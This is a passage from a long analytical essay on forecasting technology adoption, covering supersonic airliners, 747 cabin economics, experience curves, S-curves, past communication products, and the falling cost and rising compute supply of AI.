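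| Scenario | Supersonic aircraft sold by 2010 |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody builds one | 0 |
| The United States alone builds the advanced version | 400 |
| Foreign manufacturers alone build either version | 400 |
| Foreign and US manufacturers compete | 250 basic and 250 advanced |
| An international consortium builds one | 400 to 450 |

The forecast of 400 applied only if someone could develop an aircraft that was economically viable and environmentally acceptable. The Office treated fuel and airport noise as the main obstacles. A supersonic transport would burn at least 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as a subsonic one. Its total operating cost would be about 1.2 times a subsonic aircraft's with fuel at $0.50 a gallon, and 1.5 times with fuel at $2.00, in 1978 dollars. Development would cost $2 billion, and tooling and starting production would cost another $5 billion to $7 billion,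 more than any one company could afford.

Nobody built one. The Office had correctly expected subsonic aircraft to dominate for the rest of the century, and it identified the right obstacles, though it probably gave too much weight to fuel. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and for most of the next fifteen years jet fuel cost less than $0.50 a gallon in 1978 money. That should have made supersonic aircraft about as competitive as they would ever be. NASA and the manufacturers tried again in the 1990s, but ended the work in 1999 because airport noise limits were tightening and the aircraft still struggled to match subsonic costs per seat.

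The study's main weakness as a forecast is that it gave no probabilities for its scenarios, so a reader could easily take 400 as the prediction. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a viable aircraft should have expected an average of 40, with zero by far the most likely number.

### The lounges on the 747

Boeing also expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel, so it designed the 747 so that it could later carry freight. It put the cockpit above the main deck to leave room for a cargo door in the nose, and this created a small upper deck behind the pilots. Airlines turned that space into a first-class lounge.

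Lounges for coach passengers followed in the early 1970s. Airlines had ordered their 747s during a boom, but the planes arrived during a recession, when US airlines were filling only about half their seats. American Airlines replaced some coach seats with a lounge, which soon had an electric piano, and competitors added lounges too. A forecaster looking at these cabins in 1972 might reasonably have concluded that air travel was becoming roomier.

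This depended on the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares between US states from 1938 to 1978. An airline couldn't fill empty seats by undercutting a competitor, but it could offer more frequent flights, better food or a piano on board. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only within California and so was outside the board's control, charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines for trips of similar length and packed its seats more tightly. Californians already had the version of air travel that the rest of the country would get later.

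Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on costs. Suppose a flight costs $70,000 however many people are aboard, and the aircraft has room for either 350 seats or 318 seats and a lounge.

| Passengers who want to fly | Cost per passenger with the lounge | Cost per passenger with seats in its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 175 | $400 | $400 |
| 350 or more | $220 | $200 |

When only 175 people want to fly, the lounge takes up space that no passenger needs. If the regulated fare is $400, the flight breaks even, and a lounge that attracts 15 passengers from a competitor brings in an extra $6,000. When 350 people want to fly, the lounge leaves no room for 32 of them, and each remaining passenger has to pay $20 more to cover the cost of the flight. An airline without a lounge could then charge $200 and attract the passengers who would rather save the $20.

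Airlines had already removed many of their coach lounges, as fuel became expensive and traffic recovered, by the time the Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 let them compete freely on fares. The Civil Aeronautics Board had also begun approving discount fares in 1977. Deregulation made the change hard to reverse, because in the next recession airlines with half-empty aircraft could cut fares instead of installing lounges. In the late 1970s airlines increasingly put seats on the 747's upper deck as well, and in 1983 Boeing introduced a version with a longer upper deck that held more of them.

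The rule had supported an expensive version of air travel by preventing airlines from selling a cheaper one. Repealing it increased the number of people who flew and made flying less comfortable for most of them. Forecasters usually look instead for rules that hold a technology back, and expect more of everything when a government repeals one.

Luxury survived where airlines could charge for it separately. Every coach passenger paid for the piano lounge, including those who disliked lounges, but business-class beds are paid for only by the people who sleep in them. A bed that takes the floor space of four ordinary seats is worth installing if someone will pay more than four ordinary fares for it, after allowing for differences in service and weight. Some airlines have bars again for their premium passengers. In 2026, premium cabins earn a large share of revenue at the big full-service airlines.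 At Delta, premium seats were a minority of the seats but were bringing in about as much ticket revenue as the main cabin by late 2025. The predictions of roomier flight were therefore right about a small group of travellers who are very important to the airlines' profits.

### A procedure for comparing versions

The airliner case suggests four steps, which apply equally to other technologies.

1. **List the versions.** A forecaster can do this by varying one feature at a time, such as speed, space per passenger or the routes allowed. The list should include what people already use, with modest improvements, because that is often the winner and seldom attracts much attention.
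2. **Compare cost and scarce resources per user.** For airliners the resources were fuel, floor space and the hours an aircraft spends in the air. For AI they include computing capacity, which is why companies limit use of their most expensive models and offer cheaper ones alongside them.
3. **Check what the rules permit, and what they support.** The overland ban restricted the fast version, while fare control kept the roomy one alive.
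4. **Forecast each version separately.** Each one needs its own number of users, date and probability. The forecaster then adds up the users to check that the total is plausible, because the versions compete for many of the same people.

The table below applies the comparison to the airliners of the 1970s. The lounge row uses the invented cabin from above, in which the lounge replaces 9% of the seats.

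| Version | Seat-miles per hour | Fuel per seat, compared with a 747 full of seats | Main rule affecting it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concorde | 117,000 | about 4 times | No supersonic flight over US land | 14 aircraft in service |
| 747 with a lounge | about 212,000 | about 1.1 times | Fare control favoured it | Mostly gone by the early 1980s |
| 747 full of seats | 233,000 | 1 | Fare control prevented it from undercutting others | Became the normal version |

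This table looks more decisive in hindsight than it would have in 1970, when nobody knew that oil prices would quadruple or that Congress would deregulate fares. But a forecaster could have worked out which changes would alter the ranking. The lounge was worth having only while aircraft flew partly empty and competitors couldn't cut fares, so a forecast that it would last depended on forecasts of demand and of what Congress would do. A forecaster who writes down such conditions knows which news to watch for afterwards.

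Forecasts also need to count users and machines separately, because confusing them would misjudge either the manufacturers' sales or the number of people affected. In an example for the New York to Paris route in 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that about 35% of travellers would choose supersonic flights if fares were 75% higher than on subsonic ones. If 100 subsonic aircraft could carry everyone, the passengers who stayed on subsonic flights would need 65. The others would need only about 17 supersonic aircraft, because each does the work of two subsonic ones. Supersonic aircraft would thus make up 21% of the fleet but carry 35% of the passengers.

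### Supersonic versions in 2026

The same steps apply to the current attempt to revive supersonic travel. On July 2, 2026, the FAA proposed replacing the US ban on overland supersonic flight with a noise standard, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). Comments closed on August 17. The ban still applied on August 25, with exceptions only for authorised research and test flights, according to a later DLA Piper alert (2026). The FAA aims to finish this rule and another on noise thresholds by mid-2027, according to its *Supersonic Flight* page.

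The proposal would require operators to show that sonic-boom pressure at the surface stays within 0.11 pounds per square foot (Holland & Knight, 2026), so it would not legalise a new Concorde over land. In 1963 the FAA asked SST designers for no more than 1.5 pounds per square foot in supersonic cruise, about fourteen times the proposed limit.

The start-up Boom Supersonic is designing its airliner, Overture, to fly at Mach 1.7 over the ocean. Over land it would slow to between Mach 1.1 and 1.3, speeds at which the atmosphere can bend the boom away from the ground in suitable weather. National Geographic reports that the company's small test aircraft has flown supersonically six times without an audible boom. Over land, Overture would be about 30% to 50% faster than an ordinary jet at Mach 0.85. On a flight that normally cruises for four and a half hours, that saves between 1 hour and 1 hour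 35 minutes, less than half of what Concorde saved across the Atlantic. By Dubin's rule, each passenger would then pay less than half as much extra. NASA's X-59 instead has a long nose and unusual shape that soften the boom to a thump. An airliner built this way could fly faster over land, but it probably depends more on the noise thresholds in the FAA's second rule.

A forecast for the ocean version depends mainly on whether Boom can finish the aircraft and sell it at a price airlines will pay. The company has aimed for a first commercial flight around 2030. Scott Kirby, chief executive of United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers, said in October 2026 that Overture would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Boom also plans to use the same engine core in gas turbines for AI data centres, so if cores are scarce,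 airliners will have to compete with electricity generation for them.

The overland version needs all of this and a final FAA rule, so its probability for any given year can't be higher than that of the aircraft itself. A two-year delay in the rule might change the forecast for New York to Los Angeles but would hardly affect the one for New York to London.

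## Estimating cost and how adoption responds to it

Concorde stayed expensive partly because its makers could spread their costs over so few sales. Many new products also start out expensive with few sales, but some get cheaper to make as more are produced. To work out the cost limit, a forecaster needs to estimate how far the price of the chosen version will fall and how many people will buy it at each lower price. These estimates depend on each other because more sales reduce costs, which in turn leads to more sales.

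### How cost falls with experience

Many manufactured goods follow an experience curve, as solar panels do. The formula is:

> *c*(*x*) = *c*₀ (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *c*₀ is the unit cost once producers have made *x*₀ units, *c*(*x*) is the unit cost once they have made *x*, and *b* determines how steeply cost falls. Doubling *x* multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32.

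Suppose a machine costs $50,000 and would find a mass market at $10,000. At a 20% learning rate, each doubling leaves 80% of the cost, so a fivefold fall takes about 7.2 doublings. Cumulative output then has to reach roughly 148 times its starting level, which takes about 15 years if it grows by 40% a year. The answer is very sensitive to the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Doublings for a fivefold fall | Increase in cumulative output | Years at 40% growth |
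| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15.3 | about 40,000 times | 31 |
| 15% | 9.9 | about 960 times | 20 |
| 20% | 7.2 | about 148 times | 15 |
| 25% | 5.6 | about 48 times | 12 |

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, collects published learning rates of 19% to 21% for batteries (slightly below the rate for solar panels) and 10% to 15% for wind power.

Some technologies have no useful experience curve. Wagenvoort cites research arguing that small standard units, such as solar panels and batteries, suit mass production, so they get cheaper faster than large projects such as nuclear power stations. A company that has built 20 power stations needs orders for another 20 to complete one doubling. By then the designs, sites and safety rules may have changed, so its builders can't simply repeat what they learned. Experience also does little to reduce some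 parts of a product's cost. If $15,000 of the $50,000 machine is spent on a metal whose price stays the same, experience can't bring the total down to $10,000.

However, forecasters need evidence before they assume a floor like this. According to a review that Wagenvoort cites, solar plants still cost about €1 per watt or more in 2050 in nearly all the major climate and energy models. The actual average cost had already fallen to €0.995 per watt in 2019.

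Someone also has to pay for the expensive early units. Suppose the machine costs $50,000 to make once its maker has produced 1,000 of them. The next 147,000 would cost about $2.1 billion to make, but selling them at $10,000 each would bring in only about $1.5 billion. Early buyers, the manufacturer or a government must cover the difference of roughly $640 million for the price to reach $10,000.

Buyers who pay high early prices often have an unusually strong need. Carey and Elton's book *When Media Are New* gives the example of home satellite dishes, which cost $2,000 to $3,000 in the 1980s. In western states such as Montana and Idaho, which had few local stations or cable systems, 20% to 25% of households bought one anyway. A forecaster who expects an experience curve to lead to a mass market should identify such a group and check that it is large enough to pay for the first few doublings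 of cumulative production.

### From price to an S-curve

Carey and Elton measure the price of household electronics in weeks of average US household income. Early televisions and video recorders cost about six weeks' income. Radios, black-and-white televisions and colour televisions each cost 1.8 or 1.9 weeks' income by the time half of households owned one. CD players needed a much lower price to reach the same share. They cost 1.8 weeks' income at launch, and the price had to fall to 0.2 weeks' income before half of households owned one. They were a modest improvement on cassettes, and by then they had to compete with many other gadgets for the same money.

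For years, makers of personal computers used technical progress to improve their machines instead of cutting prices. In late 1997, fewer than half of US households had a computer. Ownership passed half after manufacturers introduced simpler models and the average price dropped below $1,000.

Falling prices alone can produce an S-curve in adoption. If a few households would pay a great deal for a product, most a moderate amount and a few almost nothing, a steadily falling price brings in buyers slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Word of mouth can produce the same shape, because owners persuade other people until few non-owners remain. A forecaster needs to know which of these is at work because, if the price stopped falling, growth that depends on price would stop, while growth that depends on word of mouth would continue.

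The simplest equation for an S-curve is the logistic:

> *Q*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*Q*(*t*) is the number of users at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint, the date when half of the eventual users have adopted the product. Fitting this equation to a few years of early sales gives very little information about the ceiling, because long before the midpoint the equation is almost the same as *L*e^(−*kt*₀) × e^(*kt*), which is exponential growth. Doubling *L* and moving the midpoint slightly later leaves this expression unchanged.

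Suppose two products both have a *k* of 0.3 a year. One will level off at 10 million users, with its midpoint in year 20, and the other at 20 million, with its midpoint in year 22.3. In year 10 they have about 474,000 and 486,000 users, a difference that ordinary errors in sales data could hide. In year 30 they have 9.5 million and 18.2 million.

### Estimating the ceiling

In a thesis, Wagenvoort found that ceilings estimated from early data also tend to be too low. Wagenvoort generated thousands of artificial adoption histories with a known ceiling, added random noise and fitted a logistic curve to the early part of each. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was about 40% of the true value. The error persisted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. Estimates of the early growth rate were about right throughout.

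Wagenvoort uses this difference to correct the estimated ceiling. The method generates artificial histories using the growth rate and noise estimated from the real data, and measures how far the fitting procedure underestimates their known ceilings. It then scales up the real estimate by the same proportion. In the simulations, this correction brought the median estimate at 5% adoption close to the true ceiling, and half of the estimates fell between 60% and 125% of that ceiling.

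The correction works only if the noise in the real data behaves like the simulated noise. For solar power, it projects about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024. But the solar data are about five times as noisy as the main simulations, and the correction was already less reliable at twice that noise level. The projection is a reason to distrust low ceilings for solar capacity, but it is weak evidence for the 9,000-gigawatt figure.

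For a later chapter, Wagenvoort and colleagues gathered 1,362 historical series and kept 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. An asymmetric curve fitted them well:

> *Q*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*βk*(*t* − *t*₀)))^(1/*β*), with *β* = 2/3

With *β* = 1, this is the logistic curve. With *β* = 2/3, growth peaks at about 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%, and the last users take longer to adopt. After the researchers rescaled each technology for its own ceiling, speed and starting date, this one shape accounted for 93% of the variation. It also forecast better than the logistic when they withheld the later data. Even when adoption had reached only 5% of the ceiling, the typical forecast error was less than a factor of two.

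This is an impressive record, but the sample consists of technologies that succeeded, and a forecaster doesn't know whether a new product will be one of them. Carey and Elton describe promoters of failing products who kept projecting an S-curve that never came. Subscription television sent by scrambled broadcast signal grew from 600,000 US subscribers in 1980 to more than 1.3 million in 1982, and some analysts thought it was about to take off. Cable then reached the big cities with more channels and a better picture, and the broadcast service soon faded away. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the probability that a product takes off separately from its growth if it does.

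The forecast range can also be very wide, even for a technology that has clearly succeeded. Wagenvoort and colleagues' median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice the world's electricity generation in 2024. Their 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours, because solar growth has barely begun to depart from an exponential.

### Picturephones, fax machines and mobile phones

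Forecasts for four communication products show how errors about price and use change the predicted number of buyers. The Picturephone figures come from Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, the fax figures from Schnaars's *Megamistakes*, and the telephone figures from *When Media Are New*.

| Product | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picturephone | 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and 1 million by 1980 | 33 sets in Pittsburgh after a year; national marketing abandoned in 1973 |
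| Fax machine | In 1968: sales of 500,000 within a few years | Sales of nearly 300,000 in 1987 |
| Mobile phone | In the early 1980s: 900,000 subscribers in 2000 | 106 million in the United States alone |
| Satellite phone | In 1998: 30 million subscribers by 2006 | About half a million |

AT&T spent $500 million developing the Picturephone, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*. The Los Angeles Times' *Video Telephones Are Getting Back Into the Picture* reports that when the company began offering it to homes and offices in 1970, a set cost about $160 a month with 30 minutes of calls. That was roughly a fifth of the median US household income. The service was expensive to provide because the picture took about 300 times as much bandwidth as the voice and each set needed extra wires to the exchange. Buyers also had almost nobody to call. According to *Our love affair with the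 videophone*, a 2004 paper by Schnaars and Wymbs blamed the product's failure on cost, a weak economy, the shortage of other users and the lack of any consumer need.

AT&T tried again in 1992 with a videophone that worked over an ordinary line. Each one cost about $1,600, and a pair of callers needed two, as NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500* points out. When internet video calls were still a niche product, Invention & Technology concluded that most people did not want to see the person they were talking to. But in *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*, Young (2020) described FaceTime, Skype and Zoom as easily accessible. People could now make video calls on devices they already owned at almost no extra cost, and most of their friends could answer. Low demand for expensive, dedicated videophones was therefore poor evidence about demand for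 nearly free video calls.

Fax machines required less change in what people wanted, since businesses already paid to send documents quickly. But in 1968 the machines were slow, expensive and often unable to communicate with other makers' models, and only about 4,000 were in use for business correspondence. Carey and Elton credit a common standard in the early 1980s with making the machines more useful and also cheaper, since manufacturers could produce them in larger numbers. By the 1990s, faxing a page usually cost less than posting a letter. Comparing the cost of a faxed page with that of a courier or a stamp might have helped a forecaster anticipate the boom, which extrapolating from 1970s sales would have missed.

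The consultancy McKinsey produced the mobile phone forecast for AT&T, which then left the market and later spent about $16 billion buying its way back in. The analysts apparently saw the mobile phone mainly as a tool for emergency calls, so they underestimated how many people would want one once it became cheap and convenient. The satellite phone forecast was too high because ordinary mobile networks spread so quickly that few people needed an expensive satellite connection. A price forecast for one version of a technology is therefore incomplete without one for its closest substitute.

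### The falling price of AI ability

The price of AI can mean what a company charges per token, what a buyer must pay for a fixed level of ability, or what it costs to get a finished piece of work. The first two have fallen quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. A 600-fold fall over six years means a halving about every eight months, which is faster than the rate for either class. Some of the overall decline presumably came from companies introducing new, cheaper classes of models.

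*Burning the Bridge* (2026) quotes the Stanford AI Index's finding that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across different tests and scores, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

These figures measure the price per token, but newer models often use more tokens per answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year for science questions and 12 for competition mathematics. The estimate for software repairs was also about 5, but there were too few data to rule out no fall.

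Gundlach and colleagues also estimated where the savings came from. For science questions, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year, more efficient models and software about 3.2, and tougher competition between sellers about 1.2. Multiplied together, these give the overall factor of 5. The savings from competition may run out sooner, because a seller can give up its profit margin only once, while researchers may keep finding better methods. All of these studies measure the price fall per year, not per doubling of output, so they do not establish that selling more AI makes it cheaper. Epoch AI wrote in its *2025 impact report* (2026) that it still wanted to investigate whether the recent pace would continue.

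### Why spending per task can rise

While the cost of any given score was falling, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Some invented prices show how both can happen:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Simple question using 10,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Hard task using 1 million tokens | No model can do it | $1.00 |

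In year 2, a buyer who keeps asking simple questions pays a tenth of what they paid in year 1, while one who moves on to the hardest task that AI can do pays ten times as much. A forecast of mass adoption should normally use the falling price of a fixed ability. The cost of the best model matters more for work that only that model can do.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a code editor, are particularly expensive to run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared eight models on 500 software problems and found that the cost varied widely even when the same model repeated the same problem. Much of the cost came from the text that agents read rather than the text they wrote. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model 2,700 times and found that replacing a full task description with a brief request raised token use by 30% on average,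 and by as much as 115% on some tasks.

Failed attempts add to the cost of each usable result. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had agents write tasks for training other AI models and counted the cost of rejected work. Each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, depending on the model. Two models with nearly equal scores differed in cost by a factor of 2.3, so neither a model's listed prices nor the quality of its output was enough to predict the cost of a usable task.

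### Comparing AI with a human wage

For an employer, the relevant comparison is between the cost of a finished task and the wages of someone who could do it. If a person can recognise failures and have the AI try again, the average cost is roughly:

> cost per finished task = (cost of computing per attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $60 an hour, or $120. An AI attempt costs $10 in tokens and $15 for 15 minutes of checking, and half of the attempts succeed, so a finished task costs $50 on average. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the cost falls only to $32, because most of it is now the checker's time. Raising the success rate to 90% at the original token price saves more, reducing the cost to $28. The $25-an-hour test that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply to transformative AI is also much harder to meet if the $25 has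 to cover checking and failures.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argues that the cost of agents may be rising along with the length of the tasks they can do. Ord uses measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of task each model can complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a human would need. On these figures, GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour of work on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time, so each hour's worth of successful work cost about $700, not counting the cost of checking it.

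A reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion, that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen from one leading model to the next. Even with spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled about every three months. Ord's figures are the cost of pushing a model to its limit, which few employers have to do if a newer model can soon do the same work comfortably. The result with the spending cap is therefore probably the better guide for forecasting adoption, although it too leaves out the cost of checking.

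The timing is still very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on science questions but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the computing for a task has to become ten times cheaper before employers will use AI for it, the drop would take about eight months at the faster rate and more than four years at the slower one.

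## Estimating how fast supply can grow and how much AI it can run

A lower price increases use only if producers can meet the extra demand. A forecaster can quickly test a supply forecast by comparing the growth it requires with the fastest similar build-outs of the past. If nothing comparable has ever grown that fast, the forecaster needs a good reason to expect this case to be different.

### Comparing growth with past build-outs

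Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, turn this check into a method that uses a "feasibility space", a chart of past cases on which the forecaster also plots the new one. The forecaster first states exactly what has to grow, by how much, where and by when, then looks for past cases with similar causes and measures how fast each grew relative to the size of its country or market. The forecaster plots these speeds, often against something that affects them, such as the size of the electricity system. The chart then shows whether many, few or no past cases reached the speed the new case needs. Finally, the forecaster looks for relevant differences that the chart leaves out.

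An Australian plan to replace coal power with wind and solar shows why the last step matters. Coal would first decline about as fast as it did in Britain from 1988 to 1998, then about as fast as British coal did from 2007 to 2017 or French oil-fired power did from 1974 to 1984. But Britain's decline stalled between those two periods, and its electricity demand was shrinking in the second. France was replacing oil mainly with nuclear power. The Australian plan includes neither shrinking demand nor nuclear power, so the precedents for its speed occurred under different circumstances.

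The choice of past cases can matter more than any other part of the method. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. The European Union wanted 100 gigawatts of them by 2030, but the whole world had about 0.6 gigawatts in 2021. Wind and solar power had grown by an average of 50% a year in the EU during their fastest period, and by 39% worldwide. If electrolysers grew as wind and solar had, the EU would have a 0.2% chance of reaching its target.

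The researchers then used 11 much faster cases, including American cargo ships and aircraft in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. These grew by an average of 126% a year, and the EU's chance rose to 49%. Only American wartime production exceeded 100% a year, which pulled the average well above the peacetime cases. Covid vaccinations grew faster still, but the researchers left them out as too different.

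A forecaster also has to decide how long fast growth can last. Jakhmola (2024), in *Advancing methodologies for assessing feasibility and realism in energy transitions*, tested several growth curves by withholding later data for solar power, onshore wind, nuclear power and mobile phones. Exponential curves overestimated growth, while ordinary S-curves underestimated it. The best forecasts followed an S-curve up to its midpoint and then assumed constant yearly additions. Forecasts also improved when they used data from individual countries where the technology was already well established instead of early global data. However, the countries that adopt first often have unusually good conditions. The peak growth rate of the median country, weighted by electricity generation, was generally an upper bound on the peak rate for the world.

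An empty area of a feasibility space shows only that nobody has yet achieved what it represents. A chart drawn in 1938 would probably have contained no precedent for American aircraft production during the war. The method therefore can't rule out unprecedented growth or estimate its probability without further assumptions about why past growth was slower.

The choice of unit affects whether AI's growth looks unprecedented. The world's computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, has been more than doubling each year, a rate that only wartime production reached in Odenweller and colleagues' sample. But some of that growth comes from better chips. Romeo Dean forecasts that the total area of AI chips produced will grow by about 65% a year and performance per unit of area by 35%, so output would grow about 2.2-fold a year. The 65% is fairer to compare with ships or wind turbines because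 it reflects how fast factories have to expand. It is faster than wind and solar grew, but much slower than wartime production.

### Chips, memory, data centres and electricity

AI chips start in a factory that prints circuits on silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. The finished chips need a data centre with cooling and a large supply of electricity. Because a working chip needs all of these, the scarcest one limits how many chips can run.

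Suppose each input can support 10 million chips today. Wafers and packaging double every year, memory grows by 60% and electricity by 40%. After three years there are enough wafers and packaging for 80 million chips and enough memory for 41 million, but only enough electricity for 27 million. The number of chips that all the inputs can support has therefore grown by 40% a year, the rate of the slowest input. If there had been enough electricity for 30 million chips at the start, memory would have been the limit instead. The slowest input sets the growth rate only after its spare capacity runs out.

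Lead times determine which inputs companies can increase in time to meet an unexpected rise in demand. Suppose a memory factory takes two years to build and a large grid connection takes four. If demand unexpectedly jumps in 2026, companies can add memory by 2028 but electricity only by 2030, and local votes against data centres can add to the delay. Companies can sometimes shorten the wait by paying more or generating power on site. Otherwise, forecasting electricity for 2028 mostly means counting projects that have already started.

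Even a short lag between sale and use matters when chip sales are growing quickly. Assuming a lag of one quarter, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were running. On that estimate, about a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold by then was not yet available.

### The "AI 2027" compute forecast

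Dean (2025) wrote *Compute Forecast* for "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about three years. Dean examined each input in the supply chain separately. Wafers were plentiful, since AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. Their makers had expanded capacity for each about 2.5-fold in 2024 but expected growth of only about 1.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean thought they would beat those plans and double raw capacity each year, but reduced the estimate to 1.65-fold because each new generation is harder to make. After 2027, Dean expected wafers to become the bottleneck and slow this growth to about 1.25-fold a year.

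So far the forecast has done well. The later figures in this table are Epoch AI's, apart from the last, which is an extrapolation.

| Quantity | Forecast in April 2025 | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World AI capacity, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 16 million running, 20 million sold |
| Leading company's capacity, around the end of 2025 | About 1.6 million | 1.7 million for OpenAI |
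| Power for AI, end of 2025 | 15 GW, including cooling and other overheads | More than 10 GW for the chips alone |
| Leading company's computing costs, 2026 | $40 billion | Nearly $10 billion in one quarter for Anthropic |
| World AI capacity, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | About 42 million if recent growth applies |

The cost figure, from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, covers the third quarter of 2026 and includes some infrastructure spending. Anthropic's costs were rising about fourfold a year, so its total for 2026 will probably be below $40 billion. Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The figure for the end of 2026 applies that rate to the 16 million units running at the end of 2025, on the assumption that the number of units grew as fast as capacity.

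Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, including 60 million made that year, no longer looks extreme. The capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If Dean's figure of 25 million for 2026 is about right, another year of 2.5-fold growth would give about 62 million. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Quarterly figures can also jump. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their computing capacity doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

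Electricity is harder to judge, because AI's small share of total generating capacity understates how difficult it would be to supply the power. Dean's forecast requires 62 gigawatts for AI worldwide by the end of 2027, about twice as much as a year earlier. About 50 gigawatts would be in the United States, less than 4% of the country's generating capacity. But Dean expected that capacity to grow by about 70 gigawatts, from 1,280 to 1,350. If the US share of AI power stays constant, AI would need about 42 gigawatts more than at the end of 2024, or about 60% of the growth.

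An accurate forecast of chip production is also weak evidence that the scenario's other predictions are right. Dean called the production forecast informed, but he called the section on how companies would divide their computing between training, research and customers a best guess.

### How many tokens the chips can produce

How many people AI can serve depends on more than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. There were 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, making up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers set during training), and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second.

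A model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache. The speed of the chips' arithmetic limits this stage because the model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel. The model then generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to load the model's parameters and every user's cache from memory, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move.

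For a rack of 72 GB200 chips, loading the parameters means moving 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes per second, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens requires this 1,000 times, or about 868 milliseconds in total, however many users share the rack. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory time and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The rack can do one user's arithmetic while it waits for another's data, so the slower process determines the total:

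> time to serve *B* users ≈ the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

| Users served together | Time | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.87 seconds | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 330 |

Sharing the rack among up to 869 users greatly increases its output because each loading of the parameters serves all of them. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits output, and additional users only slow one another down. Providers can also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead and have the large model check them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the limit.

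Real chips don't reach their advertised speeds. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory bandwidth, with an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate for a rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The largest tests used much less than a full rack, so the lower figure is still an extrapolation.

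For all the GB200 and GB300 chips together, the results depend heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second | Tokens read and written per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
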